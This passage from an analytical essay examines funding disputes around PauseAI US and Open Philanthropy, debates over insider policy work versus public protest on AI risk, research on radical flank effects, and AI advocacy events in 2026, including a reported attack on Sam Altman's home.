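Tax law offers a more limited explanation. American private foundations must pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying, though they may give general support to a charity that lobbies. Many charities can choose to have their own lobbying limit set by a formula. Under that formula, a group with PauseAI US's 2026 budget of $440,000 could spend $88,000 on lobbying, of which only $22,000 could go towards urging the general public to contact legislators about particular legislation. The limits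 mostly do not apply to demonstrations and public education that make no such appeal. The law could make a foundation wary of Elmore's work in Congress, but it gives no reason to refuse all support for protests or to refuse to study a pause.

If funders held back because they doubted the group's quality, those with no loyalty to Anthropic should also have hesitated, and support should have grown as the group proved itself. The record fits this fairly well. By late 2024 SFF had given PauseAI US only quick grants, and by 2026 FLI was funding it. Levin thought that doing advocacy well mattered more than picking the most neglected kind, since clumsy work could do harm. In its request for proposals, Coefficient Giving likewise looked for a track record and good strategic judgement, and it usually preferred first grants of between $200,000 and $2 million a year. Elmore's original request, made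 before those guidelines, came to $170,000 a year, which is below that range, but her current budget falls within it.

Staff shortages also explain some refusals. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, recalled that his team regularly rejected or delayed proposals that were plausibly good enough, because it had too few people to examine them. Favaloro, who made grants in technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back funding there too. If the organisation could neglect technical research, which it plainly valued, it could also neglect pause advocacy without any wish to protect Anthropic. However, Hazell also said that a week spent on an unfamiliar area could turn up exciting opportunities. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse if, as Elmore says, funders never took even a brief look at advocacy.

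If loyalty to Anthropic drove the decisions, Open Philanthropy would probably have avoided supporting policies the company disliked. The 2023 debate over licensing is a partial test. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed requiring licences to develop advanced AI. Yet several experts at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy advocated licensing, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because few others could meet the requirements. These grants show that Open Philanthropy's grantees could disagree with Anthropic, but not that Open Philanthropy would fund something that clearly hurt the company. A large grant to a group demanding an indefinite halt would be better evidence, but neither Levin nor Muehlhauser cited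 one.

Another critic, more forgiving of political caution than Habryka, gave an account closer to Elmore's. The critic said that Open Philanthropy had tried to stop several people from explaining AI risks directly to policymakers because it considered them too inexperienced. The critic also believed that Open Philanthropy's trust in AI companies had led it to steer people towards testing models and voluntary safety policies. By this account, that approach suited the companies, but Open Philanthropy's staff believed in it. The critic thought that the obstruction had eased over time.

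SFF is the clearest sign that a funder's investments do not decide its grants. Tallinn, its main donor, led the Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, yet SFF has supported a group that wants to halt Anthropic's main business. Tallinn appoints others to choose the grants because of this conflict of interest. His example suggests that keeping investors away from grant decisions can help, though the people he appoints may have sympathies of their own. It also shows that Moskovitz's shares alone are a weak explanation for Open Philanthropy's refusal. The personal ties are harder to dismiss because they involved Open Philanthropy staff, including the official in charge of AI policy grants.

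Elmore's claim that Open Philanthropy's staff deliberately lied to her rests on her own account of private conversations. Proving it would require evidence that they knew their stated reasons were false or that they hid the real one, and she has published no message or document that shows either. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a reader suggested that people simply disagreed about how well a pause movement would work and how much safety research insiders could do. Elmore replied that most objections came down to a fear of losing reputation with the AI industry and access to it. But people with that fear can still sincerely believe the arguments they give.

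Karnofsky has been fairly open about the risk that his own ties affect his judgment. When readers pressed him about his wife's shares, he apologised for seeming to dismiss the conflict and said he had not meant to deny that it affected his views. A grantmaker with friends at Anthropic could have given Elmore an honest reason for refusing her, but might have found that reason less convincing if his friends had worked elsewhere.

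## Does outside pressure help or harm the people working inside?

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included the network of government AI safety institutes, export controls on advanced chips, AI companies' own safety policies and the draft code of practice under the EU's AI Act. He thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. Still, he wanted people who were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. He also acknowledged that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people behind these successes, so his examples don't fully separate the effects of quiet work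 from those of public argument.

In his September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht went further and argued that a popular movement would do damage. One of his reasons was that nobody yet knows which policies will work, and the best candidates change with the technology. If a movement had formed around stopping at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already be unworkable. Supporters often treat a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI campaigners have no visible measure of success that could justify such a change.

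Leicht also expected other causes to take over the movement. Most people who dislike AI worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and those issues are easier to campaign on than extinction. Legislators might then satisfy the movement with rules that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Elmore's demand for an indefinite halt avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on a particular model or threshold. Her group, PauseAI US, also has some protection against capture, since its organising director, Felix De Simone, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. But it cannot impose that condition on its allies, or on a senator who wants credit for acting on AI.

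Leicht also worried about astroturfing, or passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thought they did so because they believed ordinary voters opposed it, and that they might have ignored the same opposition if someone had traced it to AI safety funders. Leicht later clarified that he objected to building democratic engagement with AI as a strategy, not to the engagement itself.

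Critics have since gained more material for such an accusation. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described sponsored social media posts about AI risk and an eight-week fellowship for online creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. PauseAI US's volunteers are real constituents, and its budget is small for a front group, but a hostile politician may not distinguish it from one.

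Leicht feared that the public would judge researchers and lobbyists by the protesters' worst moments, especially if the same funders paid for both. He advised funders to avoid movement-building and preferred narrow groups with their own constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode.

### The case for pressure

Quiet work has produced results that did not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included a transparency regime for AI. The Trump administration rescinded it, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. Campaigners hope that organised voters would deter such reversals. However, a new president can cancel an executive order without Congress, so Biden's policy may have been lost as much because it was an executive order as because it had no movement behind it.

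The moratorium vote better supports the case for outside pressure. State laws survived because senators feared their voters, as Leicht himself argued. He and Elmore therefore agree that public anger can defeat the industry, but disagree about whether organisers should try to produce it.

Insiders can also come to serve the companies they hoped to restrain. Safety researchers have won computing power for their work, but that work may help a company look responsible while it builds more dangerous models. De Simone, who used to work on environmental policy, said climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry, whereas some people in AI safety still divided the companies into good guys and bad guys. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, blamed a concern for respectability. He started a campaign on extinction risk at the advocacy group ControlAI, and he thinks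 most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger. He says policy organisations behave as though people had heard the argument and needed careful persuasion.

Katja Grace, who proposed the Firebell group, argued in November 2026 that involving the public is not very dangerous. If she is right, advocates don't need strong proof that a campaign will work before they try it. But according to Leicht, much of the harm would fall on other organisations, which may have had no part in the decision.

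The two camps read the same poll differently. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Leicht takes this sort of result as a reason to expect other causes to crowd out extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that people worried about extinction will have no influence unless they join the groups that take part.

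### Where Rob Miles disagreed

Rob Miles makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, so he had no objection to addressing the public. In autumn 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought him and Elmore together to discuss protest, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had attended her protest at Meta that September, carrying a sign that said "Careful Now". He was persuaded that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would make the world better.

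He found politics difficult because it gives so little feedback. A technical problem is complicated, but you can take it apart, while a campaign may do the opposite of what its organisers intended. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. Elmore answered that audiences take a more general message from a slogan than its literal wording. People who hear "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that not building it is an option. She considered such a slogan less detailed but still true. She also doubted that the technical problem was easier, because she had learned from her training in biology how often experiments fail for no clear reason.

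Miles also worried that campaigning could distort the campaigner's own thinking. He thought someone who phrases a claim to persuade others might forget why they phrased it that way and end up believing the distorted version. He compared careful thinking to work in a semiconductor clean room and political argument to mud wrestling. Elmore thought people could switch between the two and that the fear of contamination was excessive.

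Elmore's experience gave some support to Miles's first worry. The Meta protest's message was that the company should not release its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). She had thought this was simple, but people misread it, and someone on Twitter implied that it was racist. At the end of the conversation, Miles did not want to become an activist, but he did want somebody to do the job.

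### Experiments on radical groups

Elmore's 2023 essay relied on the idea that a radical group makes a moderate one more acceptable. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when a radical group raises or lowers support for a moderate one. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested for this effect in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656.

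Each participant read about two groups. The researchers varied the first group's goals and methods separately. In the animal experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and it either held peaceful marches or blocked offices and threw blood over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate second group.

When the first group used radical methods, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical goals had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, though they made people like the radical group less.

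PauseAI US has a radical goal but uses lawful methods. The experiments suggest that its demand alone would do little for moderate groups, and Elmore rejects the methods that did help. The results don't quite refute her, because she expected the demand for a pause to make policies such as licensing or mandatory testing look moderate, whereas the researchers measured support for an organisation. The researchers also warned that reading about the moderate and radical groups in quick succession may have sharpened the contrast, and that opponents could reverse the effect by convincing people that the two groups were really one.

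Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Nature Sustainability published the research as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

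The COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and could explain some of the increase. It is less likely to explain why support rose with awareness of Just Stop Oil in particular, although people who follow the news closely would have heard more about both. Greater awareness of the group was not associated with greater support for climate policies. There was also weak evidence of polarisation, as people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth tended to turn against those policies.

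*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a much larger French experiment with 8,001 people, found no benefit to moderates. It tested responses to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, for joining the climate movement and for climate policies. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found mixed results in two smaller experiments. A radical flank increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but only reduced support for the radicals in an American dispute over fracking.

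Studies also disagree about whether protest harms the cause itself. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reported such harm in three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Joly found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) described a similar pattern among 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain.

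The later history of Just Stop Oil is closer to what Leicht fears, because politicians used the group against their opponents. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied three years of press coverage and polling. The number of press articles mentioning oil and gas licences, the subject of the group's demand, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August. But of 250 people the researchers questioned in July, 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party "the political wing of Just Stop Oil", and ministers cited the group to justify new licences and harsher protest laws. The researchers still found no discernible effect on public opinion about climate change or the licences.

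### How much of this applies to AI?

These studies concern a cause nearly everyone in Britain had heard of. After the M25 protests, 92% of respondents said they knew of Just Stop Oil. Contrast with a radical group can help moderates only if people can tell the groups apart, which is why Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements. Probably few voters could name one AI safety organisation, let alone a moderate and a radical one.

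In Social Change Lab's report *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found a small set of groups, mostly in richer countries and split between work on present harms and work on extinction. They estimated that civic safety initiatives received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. They argued that social movements might be especially well suited to AI, because the technology changes quickly and unpredictably and movements could press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants.

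Social Change Lab's article in Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), was more doubtful about the timing. It listed five things movements need: a shared grievance, an event that prompts people to act, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. In mid-2025 AI had no such event or leader, and most people enjoyed their chatbots more than they feared them. The list comes from the history of other movements, so it helps explain why AI protests were small but doesn't show what larger ones would achieve. Social Change Lab also has a stake in the subject because studying movements is its business. According to its *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its work has influenced decisions about hundreds of thousands of dollars in funding for movements.

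The biggest gap in the evidence is that the flank experiments measured how members of the public felt about campaigners, whereas insiders need executives and officials to listen to them. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a protest outside a company makes its managers listen more to their safety team, as Elmore originally claimed. The evidence of backlash is also a poor match for her group, since most of it concerns blocked roads, vandalism or violence.

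### An error and an attack

Lawful protest also carries risks. In 2024 PauseAI US made a factual error in a protest against OpenAI's military work. Mikhail Samin, another AI safety campaigner, criticised Elmore over the error, and she replied. The protest's subject was a sensible choice for a public campaign. Social Change Lab later found that AI-enabled warfare caused more concern than any other AI risk, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*.

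The error is an example of the overstatement by activists that worried Trevor Levin. Elmore's defence of simple slogans does not apply to it, because she had told Miles that a less detailed statement could still be true. But the complaint came from someone on her own side, so it is better evidence about trust among campaigners than about harm to anyone working inside OpenAI or the government.

A far more serious incident occurred on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

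Anyone could post on that server, and 34 messages do not show that PauseAI encouraged the suspect. He had also written on his own blog about extinction from AI, an idea he could have found in many places besides PauseAI. But the messages led coverage of the attack to name PauseAI, which is the guilt by association that Leicht had predicted. Transformer argued that organising might prevent violence by giving angry people something lawful to do, and pointed out that decades of climate activism had not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners rarely tell people that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

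### Who can take credit for 2026?

Protests had started small but had grown by then. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Elmore gave a speech, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders had long treated persuading the public as a distraction.

In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September.

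Elmore's side can say that protesters had been demanding a halt for three years, that people inside the companies were now publicly asking for something similar, and that the attack on Altman's home did not stop insiders from speaking up. But the signatories and Amodei were insiders, and their requests were closer to the long-standing aims of quiet policy work than to an immediate, indefinite halt. In November, Amodei still opposed a general pause.

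The order of events doesn't show which account is right, because both sides were active throughout. AI systems also became much more capable during the same months, which could have alarmed employees and protesters without either group persuading the other. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic in March and its chief executive called for a slowdown in September, but in between he also had to worry about his own staff, his rivals and his company's newest models.
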